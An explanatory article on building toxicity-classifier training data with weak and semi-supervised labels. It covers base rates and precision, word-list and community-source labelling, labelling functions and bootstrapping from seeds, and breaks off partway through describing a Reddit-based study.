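# Weakly supervised and semi-supervised datasets for toxicity classifiers, and the risks of noisy labels

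## Toxicity classifiers and the shortage of labelled examples

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text for toxic content. "Toxic" covers insults, threats, harassment and attacks on people for traits such as race, religion or sex, and individual datasets define narrower categories with names like "offensive", "abusive" or "hateful". To build nearly all current classifiers, developers gather texts, label each one, and train a model to label new text the same way. The texts are easy to gather but slow to label, because toxic posts are a small share of what people write online and somebody has to read through the harmless ones to find them. Many dataset builders therefore let software do most of the labelling, which quickly produces millions of labelled posts, some of them wrong.

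### What goes in and what comes out

For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity classifier was Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Websites and researchers use it to score short texts from 0 to 1 on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Users choose a threshold, such as 0.7, and treat any text that scores above it as toxic. The classifier's only input is the text, so a message between friends gets the same score as an identical message between strangers.

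*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API, and found that researchers often chose the threshold ad hoc and did not report it. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026 because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

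The most familiar use of toxicity classifiers is moderation. Publishers including The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems. A platform can remove posts that score above a threshold or use the scores to choose which posts human moderators read first.

Chatbot developers use classifiers to check both users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, usually for dangerous instructions as well as toxic language. The system in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks the prompt, then rates each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial while the chatbot is still writing, so that the surrounding program can cut the reply off. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a similar system, lists two errors that come with interrupting replies. The program can stop a reply that would have turned out harmless, or stop one only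 after the user has seen the harmful part.

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to filter the training data of language models. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers trained one classifier per language, scored web documents with it, and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language, regardless of how toxic the collection was overall. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses score thresholds instead. By default, it accepts a sample whose highest score is below 0.1 and rejects one above 0.5, and it can send anything in between to a language model for another assessment. The largest developers' filtering methods are mostly unknown. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), several of them mention filtering harmful text out of their training data, but none gives precise details of what they removed or how.

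### Why random sampling fails

Toxicity classifiers need a lot of examples. HaloGuard was trained on 584,575 labelled responses, and Perspective, which covers 18 languages, relies on 38 million records. The obvious way to get examples is to pick posts at random and pay people to label them.

Few posts are toxic. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label. The base rate is the share of toxic texts in the stream where a classifier works. At a base rate of 0.6%, within that range, annotators would have to label about 1.7 million posts to find 10,000 toxic ones.

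Founta and colleagues collected five judgments per tweet. At that rate, labelling 1.7 million posts would take over 8 million judgments. They initially paid 5 cents for a batch of ten, which would bring the total to about $42,000. The total is this low because they paid half a cent per judgment; nearly half of their annotators came from Venezuela. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assume that a professional moderator reads 100 tweets an hour and earns $20 an hour. At that speed and wage, the same job would take about 83,000 hours and cost about $1.7 million.

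The base rate depends heavily on the definition and on which posts researchers discard before labelling. Founta and colleagues removed spam, retweets and very short tweets, and about 4% of their random sample was then labelled abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of an extra sample preselected as likely to be abusive. Narrower categories are much rarer. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 30,000 random English tweets for hate speech and found 58 hateful tweets, or one for roughly every 1,550 judgments. Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in early 2025. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that this understates the milder cases because Meta had just relaxed its rules. If a rate of that order is taken at face value, finding 10,000 examples takes more than 13 million labels.

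The advantage of random sampling is that the sample resembles the stream it came from. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a trade-off between cost and representative coverage, and most dataset builders have evidently chosen the lower cost. Chapagain et al. (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, trained on MetaHate, which merges 36 hate speech datasets. Of its 1.2 million distinct comments, 20.64% are labelled "hate", a higher share than a random sample of tweets would contain.

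### Kinds of label and kinds of learning

A *gold label* is one that human annotators gave and that users of the data treat as correct, even though annotators often disagree. A *weak label* comes from a word list, a rule, the source of the text, or another model, and is cheap but error-prone. A *pseudo-label* is a weak label that a trained classifier assigns to an unlabelled text.

Suppose a team has 2,000 posts with gold labels and five million unlabelled ones. If the team trains a first classifier on the 2,000 and uses it to label the rest, the 2,000 posts are the *seed*, the small starting point from which the larger dataset is built. A list of fifty abusive words could also serve as a seed. If the team uses the 2,000 posts alongside a large, noisily labelled dataset, for example to estimate how many of its labels are wrong, they are a *trusted set*, whether or not they are also a seed.

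*Weak supervision* means training on labels that are known to be imperfect. *Semi-supervised learning* addresses a shortage of labels by training on a few labelled texts together with a large pool of unlabelled ones. Poor labels and scarce labels can occur separately. For example, a team that labels five million texts using only a word list has plenty of weak labels but no gold ones.

Semi-supervised learning works only if the unlabelled texts carry some information about the labels, and the usual assumption is that similar texts tend to belong to the same class. For toxicity, this assumption is less reliable than it sounds, because a post that quotes an insult to complain about it looks much like the insult itself. Tonneau and colleagues found such quotations among the posts that classifiers wrongly scored as most hateful.

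The terms "weakly supervised" and "semi-supervised" overlap in practice. Once a classifier has labelled the unlabelled examples, the team is training on imperfect labels, so different authors use different terms for the same project.

### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier gets right, is nearly useless when one class is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) checked a language model's classifications against hand labels for 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, three of which were hateful. The model found one of the three and wrongly flagged a piece of satire. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as that of a program that called every post harmless.

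More useful measures look at the classes separately:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are toxic. In the Bluesky example it is one out of two, or 0.50.
- **Recall** is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags, here one out of three, or 0.33.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here one out of 130.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of them is low, and here it is 0.40.

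All four measures depend on the threshold. Raising it usually improves precision and lowers recall. Two further measures don't require choosing a threshold because they are based on how the classifier ranks posts by score.

AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is calculated by finding, at each toxic post in the ranked list, the share of posts up to and including that one that are toxic, and then averaging those shares. If the only two toxic posts are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. Average precision equals the area under the precision-recall curve, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the base rate, the share of all posts that are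 toxic.

AUC and average precision can differ widely on rare classes. If 10 of 100,000 posts are toxic and a classifier ranks all 10 directly below 1,000 harmless ones, the AUC is 0.99 but the average precision is about 0.005. The average precision describes much better what a moderator reading from the top would see.

Tonneau and colleagues chose average precision for this reason. On their random English tweets, the best classifier (Perspective's identity-attack score) reached 0.11, which is more than fifty times the score of a random ranking but still poor in absolute terms. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of their eight languages. Yet about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. That is good enough for choosing which tweets humans should review, even though that group contains roughly twenty other tweets for every hateful one.

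### Base rates and precision

Precision drops sharply when toxic posts are rare, because even a small error rate on the many harmless posts produces a large number of false positives. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 posts are toxic, and that an automatic labeller catches 80% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 8,000 of the 10,000 toxic posts and 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only 29% of the 27,800 flagged posts are toxic.

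With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same labeller, with recall and false positive rate held fixed, gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Posts flagged per million | Of these, toxic | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,780 | 800 | 4% |
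| 1% | 27,800 | 8,000 | 29% |
| 3% | 43,400 | 24,000 | 55% |
| 20% | 176,000 | 160,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 410,000 | 400,000 | 98% |

This labeller has a precision of 91% on a dataset where one post in five is toxic, but only 29% on a stream where one in a hundred is. Reaching 90% on that stream without losing recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.09%.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises Perspective's scores against a dataset that is half toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant exactly an 80% probability that a post in that dataset is toxic, the same score would mean a probability of only about 4% in a stream where 1% of posts are toxic.

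A company can report the same mistakes as a share of its removals or as a share of all posts, and the two error rates can differ greatly. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta stated that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all posts on Facebook and Instagram. The first figure is one minus precision, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram across all its content rules.

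Even at 29% precision, a labeller can save annotators a lot of reading. Checking the 27,800 flagged posts gives them 8,000 toxic examples, whereas they would have to read about 800,000 randomly chosen posts to find as many. If nobody checks the flagged posts, 19,800 harmless ones stay in the dataset labelled "toxic", and a classifier trained on them may learn the labeller's mistakes. Even if people check every flagged post, the dataset still lacks the 2,000 toxic posts that the labeller missed, so a classifier can do well on data of this kind and much worse on ordinary traffic. *HateDay* (2024) reports such a gap for existing hate speech detectors tested on randomly sampled tweets.

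## Labels from word lists, source communities and written rules

A team can label millions of posts without reading them by relying on its knowledge of which words are offensive, which online communities exist to spread hatred, and what abuse usually looks like. These labels cost almost nothing, but each source produces its own kinds of error.

### Word lists

The simplest labeller is a program that marks a post as toxic if it contains any word on a list of offensive words, and as harmless otherwise. Anyone can inspect the list, the program runs on a laptop, and it finds a lot of *explicit abuse*, meaning abuse that uses offensive words.

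Labelling by word list misses implicit abuse, which is abusive in meaning but contains no abusive words. In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) examined racist posts that a classifier trained on keyword labels had missed. One described Black people as animals and another mocked Holocaust victims in an imitated accent, but neither contained a slur. People also evade word lists by misspelling words or replacing letters with symbols.

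The list also flags people who abuse nobody. Members of a targeted group may call themselves by a reclaimed slur, and someone reporting an insult often quotes it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how systems that treat mentioning hateful words as using them misclassify replies that oppose hatred. Exempting all quotations would not solve this, because people can also use quotation to hide what they mean.

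These errors are systematic. Running the same list on ten million posts instead of one million produces about ten times as many of the same mistakes, and a classifier trained on these labels can learn the mistakes as a consistent pattern.

A word list can also be much too broad. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used one to label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it matched 36% of them. Only 11.7% of comments in the full dataset contain a personal attack. At that rate, at most a third of the matches could be attacks, even if the list caught every attack.

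Topical words make the problem worse because the targets of hatred and their attackers discuss the same subjects. Saleem and colleagues extracted the most characteristic words of a fat-shaming community on Reddit and of a weight-loss support community. The overlap between the two sets (shared words divided by all words in either set) was 0.76. The overlap was 0.28 for a racist community and an anti-racist one.

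### Starting from the name of a category

Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, automatically expanded one word per category, such as "women" or "Muslim", into a list of related words. Their method, adapted from X-Class, represents each word as a vector averaged over all its occurrences in the dataset. Starting from the category name, it adds up to 100 words with the most similar vectors, giving later additions less weight. It stops early if the additions start to change which words are nearest to the category.

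The method then compares each post with the categories, clusters similar posts, and trains a classifier on the half of each cluster that fits best. Jin and colleagues noticed that frequent categories distorted the clusters of rare ones, so they kept a post only if the clustering and a direct comparison with the category's words gave the same label.

They tested this on the Waseem dataset, which contains tweets labelled sexist or racist, and on about 8,400 posts drawn from the SBIC dataset. Those posts come from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and each attacks one of six groups. The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories.

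| Method | Gold labels used in training | Waseem | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the category names in the post | none | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Count the expanded keywords | none | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Adapted X-Class | none | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| BERT, a standard language model | all | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Counting more keywords alone didn't help on SBIC. The expanded list raised average recall from 0.40 to 0.45 but lowered average precision from 0.85 to 0.48. Most of the method's improvement came from training a classifier on the clearest posts.

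The results across datasets depended on what the unlabelled posts contained. BERT, trained on gold labels from SBIC, scored 0.93 on the Waseem tweets. The weakly supervised method scored 0.92 when it learned from SBIC and 0.96 when it learned from unlabelled Waseem tweets. When it learned from Waseem tweets and was tested on SBIC, it scored only 0.58. It failed on posts attacking Asian or LGBT people. The word "Asian" occurred four times in the Waseem training tweets, always before "women" or "girls", so the method collected irrelevant keywords for that category.

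All the posts in these experiments were already known to be hateful, and the task was to sort them by target. Jin and colleagues state that this isn't hate speech detection. A vocabulary-based method can sort posts by target more easily than it can detect hate speech, because sexist and racist posts tend to mention different things, whereas an attack on a group and a defence of it may share most of their words.

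### The community a text comes from

A team can label posts by source instead of wording, marking everything posted in a hateful community as hateful and posts from elsewhere as harmless. This captures implicit abuse that a word list would miss, and the team doesn't have to define that abuse in advance.

Saleem and colleagues did this with three subreddits (Reddit's discussion communities) that target Black people, fat people and women. For the subreddit that targets Black people, a classifier trained on source labels had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.73. The most precise of three classifiers trained on keyword labels had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.44.

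However, the comparison is biased towards the source labels, because the test counted a comment as hateful if it came from the hateful subreddit, which is what the source-trained classifier had learned to predict. The keyword lists were also a weak baseline, since software had extracted them from the subreddits, and one extraction method ranked ordinary words like "time" and "work" highly.

The researchers read the classifiers' apparent mistakes and found that many were mistakes in the labels. Most of the comments the classifiers seemed to miss were harmless chatter, such as discussion of whether banning users by internet address works. Some of the apparent false alarms were racist comments from other parts of Reddit. The classifiers worked about as well on similar communities on another site, Voat. However, a classifier trained on hatred of one group did badly on hatred of another, with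 F1 between 0.32 and 0.51.

Labelling posts by source also mixes up toxicity with other differences between sites, such as slang, topics and post length. A classifier trained on 4chan posts labelled "hateful" and Reddit posts labelled "harmless" could score well by recognising which site a post came from.

Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023) designed the dataset in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* with this problem in mind. They gathered 4.3 million posts from sources including white supremacist forums, leaked chats, and 4chan users who had chosen Nazi or Confederate flags. To reduce the chatter, they removed posts of ten words or fewer and sorted the rest into 30 topics with a topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together. One researcher read 20 posts from each topic, and the team kept the six topics with the most white supremacist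 ideology. After sampling, 118,842 posts remained.

They contrasted these with 159,019 neutral texts on similar topics and from similar platforms and dates, such as comments from general politics subreddits. They also added 87,807 texts from anti-racist subreddits, organisations and blogs. These texts mention the same groups as white supremacist texts, but supportively, so they are counter-examples to the idea that any mention of a minority is hateful.

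Yoder and colleagues tested on hand-labelled posts, where recognising the site would not help. Each figure in the table is an AUC on data from a collection the classifier had not trained on. The percentages are the share of white supremacist texts in each test set.

| Training labels | Tweets (55%) | Forum posts (7%) | Tweets (2%) | Offline propaganda (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 0.552 | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.685 |
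| By source only | 0.710 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Both | 0.700 | 0.898 | 0.889 | 0.892 |

Source labels beat the available hand labels on all four evaluation datasets, and adding hand labels helped on three. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the figures come from single runs and the team chose six topics after finding that this number gave the best results on those same datasets. An older classifier, trained only on one set of 1,999 hand-labelled tweets, scored 0.891 on the propaganda, practically the same as source and hand labels combined.

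The anti-racist texts reduced bias. On 762 constructed sentences that mention minorities without hatred, including reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse, the share wrongly flagged fell from 39.5% to 30.8%, but the average AUC on the other test sets also fell, from 0.843 to 0.828. The reduction in bias seems to outweigh the loss in AUC, but a classifier that flags three in ten harmless mentions of a minority still needs human checking.

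### Rules that vote or abstain

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed a common format for all such sources. A *labelling function* is a short program that labels a text toxic or not toxic, or abstains. It can use a word list, look up the source of a post, or call an existing classifier. Its *coverage* is the share of texts it labels.

On the Wikipedia comments, Castro-González and colleagues combined their word list with a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. One function voted "abuse" on comments with a strongly negative score (7% of them), and another voted "not abuse" on those scored mildly positive or higher (41%). A further function, which almost never applied, voted "abuse" on comments close to the 10,000-character limit, because some attackers repeat an insult until they run out of space.

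Rules can also use information about who wrote a post. *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) treats a mention of a strongly liberal outlet as probable criticism if the user mostly engages with strongly conservative media. A similar rule might help with reclaimed slurs if the dataset's creators had reliable information about the speaker.

The errors depend on the rule. A sentiment rule tends to mark angry complaints as abuse and sarcastic compliments as harmless, while a length rule flags long, careful arguments along with repeated insults. Texts that no rule covers stay unlabelled. Researchers combine rules with different weaknesses in the hope that their errors will offset each other, but this requires a way to choose a label when the rules conflict.

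### Combining votes without gold labels

A majority vote treats a good rule and a poor one alike. If the team knows how accurate each rule is, it can do better. Let *b* be the base rate, *aᵢ* the accuracy of rule *i* when it votes, and *vᵢ* its vote: +1 for toxic, −1 for not toxic and 0 for abstaining. If the rules make their errors independently, and each is equally accurate on toxic and harmless posts, then:

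log-odds of toxic = log(*b* / (1 − *b*)) + Σ *vᵢ* × log(*aᵢ* / (1 − *aᵢ*))

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the post is toxic to the probability that it isn't. A rule with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, because it is no more accurate than random guessing.

Take a post that insults immigrants without using a swear word. Rule A votes toxic because the post comes from a hateful community. Rule B finds no listed word and rule C finds no negative sentiment, so both vote not toxic. Suppose their accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and that half of all posts are toxic. With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, and the log-odds is:

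2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94

This gives a 72% probability that the post is toxic, although the majority voted that it was not. The probability depends heavily on the base rate. With the same votes, it would be 22% if one post in ten were toxic, and 2.5% if one in a hundred were. The basic model of Ratner and colleagues assumes equal numbers of each class, which is far from true of most streams of posts.

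The accuracies are normally unknown, but a team can estimate them from how often the rules agree. Two accurate rules will agree often, because both are usually right. If rules A and B vote on every post and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement of A and B = *a*A × *a*B + (1 − *a*A) × (1 − *a*B)

With the accuracies above, A and B agree on 66% of posts, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. To work backwards, double each agreement rate and subtract 1. This gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, and each of these numbers equals (2*a* − 1) for one rule times (2*a* − 1) for the other. It follows that:

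(2*a*A − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

So 2*a*A − 1 is 0.8 and *a*A is 0.9, which is the correct value, and the calculation used no gold labels. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A wrong 90% of the time. The agreements alone cannot rule this out, so the team has to assume that its rules are mostly better than guessing.

Ratner and colleagues estimate the rules' accuracies by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable, which also works when there are many rules that often abstain. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a similar method for estimating the error rates of human observers when the true answers are unknown. It alternates between estimating the answers from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers. When the rules are independent, data programming is essentially the same model, except that a few programs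 each label a large part of the dataset instead of many people each labeling a little.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the approach into a software system. A *label model* combines the rules' votes into a probability for each text. An ordinary classifier then trains on these probabilities, so uncertain labels influence it less than confident ones. The classifier can learn from words that don't appear in the rules. In a medical example, none of the 33 rules voted on a sentence linking magnesium to a muscle disease, but the trained classifier labelled it correctly.

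In five applications, weighting the votes made the labels 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The gain is small when most texts receive only one vote, because there are few conflicts to settle, and when they receive very many, because a simple majority is usually right.

### Two rules from one word list

The formula counts every vote as separate evidence, so it can give the wrong probability when rules share a source. Suppose the team adds a rule D that applies rule B's word list after reducing each word to its dictionary form. If D always votes the same way as B, it adds no information. The formula still subtracts another 0.85, and the probability that the post about immigrants is toxic falls from 72% to 52%. Another copy lowers it to 32%, and the post is labelled harmless.

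The estimated accuracies are also wrong. B and D agree on every post, and each agrees with A on 66% of them. For these three rules, the calculation from the previous section gives an accuracy of 100% for B and D and 66% for A. B and D get a perfect estimate because they use the same word list. A is the best rule, but its estimate is low because it often disagrees with that list.

Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case in the Snorkel paper, with five identical rules that guess at random and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical rules at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

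Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of rules that agree more often than their accuracy explains, and includes those correlations in the model. A team can also choose rules from unrelated sources and check how much they overlap. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for errors in a benchmark of database queries, reports an average correlation of only 0.081 between rules of different categories. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rules are independent. Two accurate rules should correlate somewhat because both tend to match the correct label, so a low correlation may also mean that some rules are weak.

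None of these checks detects an error that all the rules share. If every rule depends on offensive words or an angry tone, they will all label a politely worded stereotype "not toxic", and the label model will assign a high probability to that wrong label. Finding such errors requires some gold labels, which raises the question of whether the team should have trained on gold labels instead.

### Rules compared with a few hundred hand labels

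Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, argued that researchers had greatly overestimated the benefits of weak supervision. Published methods used clean labels, often thousands of them, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without clean labels, the methods did no better than the weak labels they had started from. Training directly on the clean labels usually worked better. On most of the text classification tasks, about ten clean examples per class were enough to beat one of the best weakly supervised methods.

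Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the tasks had been too easy. They measured the *crossover point*, the number of hand labels at which training on those labels alone matches a method that also uses rules. On four of six older tasks it was below 200, which supports Zhu and colleagues. On two new tasks, with 31 and 77 categories, it was above 1,000. The quality of the rules also mattered, since rewriting them with a specialist's help on a chemistry task raised the crossover from about 800 labels to about 1,600.

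Neither benchmark includes toxicity. A toxicity dataset has only two classes, like the easy tasks, but toxic posts are rare. That makes it more like a task that Zhang and colleagues built from unfair terms in online contracts, where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class. On that task, 200 hand labels gave an F1 of 0.35 alone and 0.58 when combined with rules. Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, the simplest ways of combining votes, matched or beat the newer label models in most comparisons.

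Castro-González and colleagues ran the nearest direct test, on Wikipedia attacks, with 16 to 1,024 training labels. Fine-tuning a small language model on hand labels gave the best results among the methods trained on comments with the natural share of attacks. Weak supervision did best when half of the training comments were attacks, but it relied heavily on human labels. Some of its labelling functions reproduced human annotators' votes, and the researchers fitted the functions' weights to gold labels and used another 100 labelled comments to refine the functions.

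A balanced training set also takes more annotation than its size suggests. To find 512 attacks, annotators have to read about 4,400 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, and far more where abuse is rarer. For rare kinds of abuse, labelling a few hundred posts by hand is therefore a low-effort alternative to rules only if the team can find toxic posts without reading random samples.

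## Growing a dataset in rounds from a small seed

Bootstrapping is one way to find toxic posts without reading random samples. A team uses a small seed to label more posts, trains a classifier on those posts, and uses it to label more. The dataset can grow to many times the size of the seed with little further human work, but each round's classifier is also trained on the labeling errors from the round before.

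### The loop

*Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (2024) traces the typical form of the loop to work by Yarowsky in 1995. For toxicity, it goes like this:

1. Label a first set of posts with the seed. If the seed is a word list, random posts usually stand in for harmless ones. If it is an annotated set, this step is already done.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled posts.
3. Score the unlabelled posts with the classifier.
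4. Add the posts it is most confident about, for example those above 0.9, to the training set with the classifier's labels.
5. Train again on the larger set and go back to step 3.
6. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, when no more posts pass the threshold, or when results on separate gold labels get worse.

*Self-training* is the version in which a classifier learns from its own pseudo-labels, usually alongside the gold labels it started with.

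The loop can find abuse that the seed doesn't cover because abusive posts usually contain more than one sign of abuse. If many posts with a seed slur also tell the target to "go back home", the classifier learns that phrase, finds posts that use it without the slur, and learns more expressions from them.

### Semantic drift

The same mechanism can also cause errors. Posts with slurs against immigrants also contain words like "border" and "visa". If the classifier gives those words some weight, it labels a few ordinary posts about immigration as toxic. In the next round, it trains on these posts and gives weight to more of the ordinary vocabulary of immigration politics. This is *semantic drift*, in which the posts a classifier labels toxic gradually stop matching the original definition. *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015) describes the same problem in software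 that extracts facts from text, where unrelated extractions produce faulty patterns and the problem gets worse with each round.

A single seed word that isn't hateful can bring more such words into the list. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), which expands lists of hateful words by adding words with similar meanings, gives the example of "India". If that word stays in the seed list, the system adds the names of other countries.

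Errors compound when a classifier is retrained on its own labels. Suppose a seed labels 1,000 posts as toxic and 95% of these labels are right. Each round doubles the set, and the share of correct labels among the new posts is 0.9 times the share in the set the classifier trained on. After four rounds there are 16,000 posts, and 77% of the labels are right. If the first classifier had labelled all 15,000 new posts without retraining, the figure would be 86%. The difference comes entirely from training on earlier mistakes. However, the first classifier would have had more trouble finding 15,000 posts, because it could recognise fewer expressions.

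In an experiment outside toxicity, repeated self-labelling lowered the accuracy of a small model that reads images and text, probably because it reinforced early mistakes (*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, 2025). *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared fixed labels from an early version of a model with labels that the model kept updating as it trained on mathematics. The fixed labels kept training stable and gave comparable performance.

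Raising the confidence threshold has limited benefit because neural networks are often overconfident, so some wrong labels pass even a strict threshold. The most confident cases also tend to be the most similar to the seed, so they add little new information. Drift is hard to notice from inside the loop, because a classifier that has learned to label mentions of immigration as abuse will produce labels that match its own predictions. A team needs gold labels that never enter the loop, or a second source of labels that makes different mistakes. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses a second source and accepts a classifier's label only if it matches a separate label based on either the sound or the words.

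### Twenty slurs and ten million tweets

Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, tried to limit drift by running two very different learners side by side. One searches for new slurs, and the other is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a tweet word by word and can, in principle, detect implicit abuse. They hoped each learner would find hateful tweets the other missed, and that the two would make different errors.

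1. The researchers chose 20 slurs from online databases, preferring frequent ones and leaving out any that were ambiguous or outdated. They searched for them in 10 million random tweets from October 2016 and labelled the 8,866 matching tweets hateful.
2. The slur learner looked at every word that occurred at least ten times in the hateful tweets. It divided the word's frequency there by its frequency in the unlabelled tweets. If the result was above 100, the word became a new slur, and every tweet containing it became hateful.
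3. The LSTM trained on the hateful tweets plus ten times as many random tweets, which counted as harmless. It then labelled a tweet hateful if its confidence was at least 0.9. The 1:10 ratio and the high threshold were both meant to make it cautious.
4. Both learners' finds went into a shared set of hateful tweets, and both learners started again from that set.
5. The loop was to stop once the LSTM's precision fell below 0.6 on an existing set of hand-labelled tweets. It ran for four rounds.

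The shared set grew to 12,776 tweets after one round, 27,274 after two and 50,721 after three. In the fourth round, the LSTM alone added 22,768, bringing the total to at least 73,000. Gao and colleagues estimated from a random sample that about 0.6% of tweets were hateful, or about 62,000 in the whole pool, so the system had probably labelled more tweets hateful than actually were.

They then ran the system on 62 million tweets from the weeks around the US election. For each system they compared, human annotators read 1,000 of the tweets it had flagged.

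| System | Tweets flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both learners together | 509,897 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Slur learner alone | 166,535 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LSTM alone | 491,421 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| LSTM trained on 16,000 hand-labelled tweets | 62,226 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The two learners clearly helped each other, since together they had better precision and recall than either had alone. The comparison with hand labels is less clear-cut. The bootstrapped system found about 215,000 hateful tweets and raised about 295,000 false alarms, compared with 49,000 and 13,000 for the LSTM trained on hand labels. Both used a threshold of 0.9, which may have suited the hand-label LSTM less well and so may explain part of the gap in F1.

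The recall figures are rough because nobody knows how many of the 62 million tweets were hateful. Gao and colleagues extrapolated from a random sample of 5,000, of which 31 were hateful. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the combined system's true recall anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.82. This error doesn't affect the ranking of the systems by recall, because the same estimate applies to all of them.

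The table also allows an estimate of the LSTM's precision on tweets that the slur learner did not flag. The LSTM flagged about 249,000 of these, which should include most of the implicit abuse that the system found. Subtracting the slur learner's estimated hateful tweets from the combined total leaves about 67,000 hateful ones among them, a precision of roughly 27%. Gao and colleagues counted tweets that paraphrase someone else's hate speech as hateful, and a narrower definition would give lower precision.

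### What the slur learner learned

The slur learner found 306 terms, of which 45 were already in slur databases. Gao and colleagues considered 86 of the 261 new terms to be strong slurs. The other 175, such as "supremacist" and "Zionism", came from discussions of identity and politics. Since one listed term was enough to label a tweet hateful, a tweet condemning white supremacists could enter the training data as an example of hate.

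The scoring rule helps explain this. In the first round, the labelled tweets made up only about 0.09% of the pool, so a word could reach a score of 100 if roughly 9% of the tweets that used it also contained a seed slur. A score of 100 therefore allowed words that people mostly used in tweets without any slur.

Even the 20 slurs in the seed could produce some wrong labels. One is also an ordinary word for a narrow opening, and another is also a place name. Members of the groups concerned have reclaimed some slurs as well.

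The stopping rule did not prevent any of this. The final system had a precision of 0.63 on the hand-labelled tweets, where hate is far more common than on Twitter as a whole, and 0.42 on the election tweets. A stopping rule therefore needs test data with a realistic base rate.

### From 800 words to 20 million Reddit posts

Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues at Amazon wanted a classifier for conversations with chatbots. In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018), they used a seed list to choose communities and then posts. Their category, "sensitive", is broader than toxic and includes sexual content and contentious political statements.

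1. They started with a blacklist of over 800 words and calculated, for each of more than 5,000 subreddits, what percentage of all words was on the list.
2. They treated the 144 subreddits above 1% as sensitive and the 2,802 below 0.2% as non-sensitive, and trained a first classifier on posts from the two groups. They assumed that communities that use many listed words also write sensitive posts without them.
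3. They trained another classifier on hand-labelled comments from Wikipedia and used it to score the Reddit posts.
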